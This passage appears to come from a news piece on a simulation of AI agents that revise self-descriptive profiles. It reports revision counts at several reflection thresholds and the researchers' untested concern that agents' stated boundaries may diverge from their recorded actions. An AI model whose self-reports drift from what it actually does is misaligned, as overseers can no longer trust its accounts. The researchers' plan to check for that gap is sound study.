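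The reflection schedule also affected how often agents revised their profiles. In a separate test with one run of 40 steps at each setting, agents made five revisions with a threshold of 40, two with a threshold of 80 and one with a threshold of 150. An agent's stated identity might therefore stay the same only because the software gave the agent few chances to revise it.

Ng and colleagues caution that a new boundary doesn't show that the agent's actions have changed. The simulation records actions and lets agents break their stated boundaries, so the two could be compared, but the researchers had not yet run their planned test for discrepancies between actions and memories. The agent that vowed not to rationalise inaction may have become more active, or it may have kept waiting while its profile became more self-critical.
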